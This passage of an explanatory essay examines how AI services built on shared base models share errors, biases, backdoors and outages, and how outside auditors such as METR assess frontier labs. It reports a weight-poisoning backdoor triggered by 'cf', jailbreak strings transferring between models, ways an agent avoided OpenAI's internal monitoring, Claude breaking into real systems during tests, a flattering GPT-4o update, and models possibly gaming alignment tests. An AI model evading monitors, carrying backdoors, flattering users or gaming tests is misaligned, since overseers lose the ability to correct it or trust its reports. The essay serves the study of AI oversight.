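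The second leaderboard gives enough information about the models to separate some of the causes. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 40% agreement between two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures. A shared developer adds about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8. A pair sharing both would agree about 41 points more often than chance, compared with about 27 points for a pair sharing neither. Most of the similarity therefore seems to come from things that nearly all developers share, such as web text, training methods and the questions themselves.

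A shared architecture is only a rough proxy for a shared base model, since two companies can train the same design from different random weights. Models that do share weights can make very similar errors. On the first leaderboard, a Llama model that accepts images, which Meta built on top of an earlier text-only Llama, gave the same answer as the earlier model 97% of the time when both were wrong. Outsiders can't always tell which models are related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

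More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use one strong model to check another, but part of the overlap may come from faulty tests. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the question set behind the first leaderboard, contain errors. As a model's real mistakes become rarer, such questions make up a larger share of its apparent ones.

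Kim and colleagues' agreement rates can't simply replace *ρ* in the checker formula. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the shop needs to know how often the checkers are wrong together.

### Shared judgments in hiring

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real résumés. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all 20 had used one model for the same job, 75% would have received none.

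Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, and 20 perfect judges would also have rejected the same 75%. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which someone is shut out everywhere. It also finds that considerations of people's agency point both ways, because a single algorithm might make it harder in some respects to work toward a better outcome and easier in others to game the system. According to earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite, about the same number of people get hired either way, and those with several offers gain more choice.

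Sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, showed that even a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall if competing employers all adopt it. An employer that loses its first choice to a competitor has to choose from the remaining applicants using the same ranking the competitor used, without an independent assessment.

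### Models that judge similar models

For AI oversight, the most direct evidence comes from models that grade other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree because both are right. In its simplest form, their measure is

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)/(1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

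Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree about 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, *κ* is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

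Nine judge models marked written answers from other models as right or wrong without seeing an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, but similarity still mattered for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

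A model that judges another model's answers will approve errors based on false beliefs they share, even if it has no bias toward related models. Goel and colleagues also found that a stronger model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less similar, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A developer that uses its best model to supervise its next one may therefore be using the least independent kind of checker.

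### Flaws that survive fine-tuning

A service can also inherit a specific defect from its base model. Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig planted one in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). They altered the weights of BERT so that rare strings of letters, such as "cf", would act as triggers. Then, as an unsuspecting customer might, they fine-tuned the model to classify reviews as positive or negative. The classifier worked normally on ordinary reviews, but it labeled nearly every negative review containing a trigger as positive. The attack was less effective against spam classifiers.

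Ryan Steed and colleagues found much less inheritance when they studied social bias in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). Reducing the bias in a pretrained model did little to make the fine-tuned classifiers less discriminatory. The fine-tuning data explained the classifiers' bias better than the pretrained model's bias did.

These results are compatible if fine-tuning mainly corrects or replaces what its examples cover. A company's data is full of ordinary statements about men and women, but it almost never contains the trigger "cf". The flaws that matter most for safety are probably more like the trigger, because a company has no examples of how its chatbot should behave in situations its developers never imagined.

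Attackers can benefit from relationships between models as well. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that would make Vicuna, an open model, answer harmful requests. The strings also worked most of the time on GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference. Vicuna's base model was Llama, so if they were right, the weakness followed the training data and not the base model. (Subliminal learning gives traits another route between models, and a much easier one when the models share starting weights.)

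### When the supplier goes down

On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software on its computing clusters. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the interface other companies use to access OpenAI's models all failed or worked poorly for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, the software had passed a test on a smaller cluster but overloaded the control systems of the largest ones. Engineers needed those control systems to remove the software.

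The services failed together because they depended on one host, not because of a fault in the models. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have avoided the problem. Buying from two developers doesn't always prevent simultaneous outages. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Any estimate of how a base model concentrates risk should leave out failures like these, although the distinction may not matter to a business whose chatbot has stopped working.

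### The case for one model examined well

Sharing a base model can make a flaw in the model itself easier to fix. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and users didn't have to install anything. If thousands of companies had trained separate models with the same flaw, each would have had to find and fix it.

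Expert attention is also scarce. Six skilled assessors who each work 230 days a year have a total of 1,380 working days. They could spend all of that time on one base model, or about 1.4 days on each of 1,000 models. The European Union's stricter duties for the largest models rest partly on the advantage of concentrating assessment in this way.

Suppose any model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. With 1,000 separate models and a brief inspection of each that catches a fifth of the flaws, about 40 flawed services remain. With one base model and a thorough inspection that catches four-fifths, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 services are flawed, for an average of 10. The shared model leaves fewer flawed services on average, but its worst case has 25 times as many as the usual outcome with separate models. If harm grows in proportion to the number of flawed services, sharing is the better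 choice. If the 1,000 can act together, or if society can recover from 40 failures but not from 1,000, sharing may not be the better choice.

The comparison depends heavily on the four-fifths figure. If the thorough inspection catches no more than the brief one, sharing a base model gives the same average outcome but a far worse tail.

### What outside assessors could see in autumn 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, provided the best public test of such inspections. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the report far from sufficient to rule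 out misalignment and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Limited capability is a poor basis for long-term reassurance because each new model is more capable.

METR describes this October review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not the deep examination that the argument for sharing requires. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

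Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

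METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to trust its reading of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

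More access led METR to a more specific disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

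Even preparing to share transcripts with outsiders can reveal problems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. That search missed a set of tests with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth case only while collecting transcripts to give to METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

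OpenAI gave outsiders similar opportunities. METR reported in October that researchers with three weeks of deep access had found several ways for an agent to avoid the company's internal monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. It now monitors every run of its most capable models. Sharing a base model makes this kind of central repair possible. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The four organizations can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

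Outside audits of AI companies may soon become normal. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are due to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set.

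Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper version of this problem, which is that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check accounts against established rules. Developers publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outsiders to verify safety claims eventually, but worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. On this view, nobody can yet estimate the four-fifths figure in the example above.

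### What an audit leaves out

An audit describes a model at one point in time. METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's July models appeared in November, 16 weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 in between. Further elicitation may also reveal new abilities in the old model after the audit ends.

Most of this work also concerns what models do inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives about a page of its long section on misalignment to the claim that use by outsiders is less likely than internal use to cause a catastrophe. This emphasis makes sense, because developers use their newest models before anyone else does and may give them access to code, training systems and weights. But a bank can learn fairly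 little about BankHelper from this work.

A bank that builds a service on a shared base model can change the system in ways that the auditors who examined the model's developer never saw, for example by fine-tuning the model on old transcripts or connecting the service to payments. The developer may not know about either change. It can watch for misuse on its own computers, but it can't inspect the bank's payment software. Someone would have to test the finished service again, with the bank's data and permissions.

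Many services also run on models outside these arrangements. None of the six companies in the December plan develops the Chinese models that were popular on OpenRouter in November. If auditors find a flaw in an open-weight model, its developer can publish a corrected version, but each company with a copy has to decide whether to install it. The argument that one repair reaches everyone therefore applies mainly to models that their developers host.

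Finally, auditors can share blind spots. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million of the transcripts in its larger search, and its risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment. Goel and colleagues' results are a reason to add a judge from another model family, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would remove only part of the overlap. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect the public's view of two leading developers. OpenAI's four assessors should do better than one if their methods differ enough to miss different things. But if all four rely on similar tests that a model has learned to recognize, their agreement will provide little more evidence than a single assessment.
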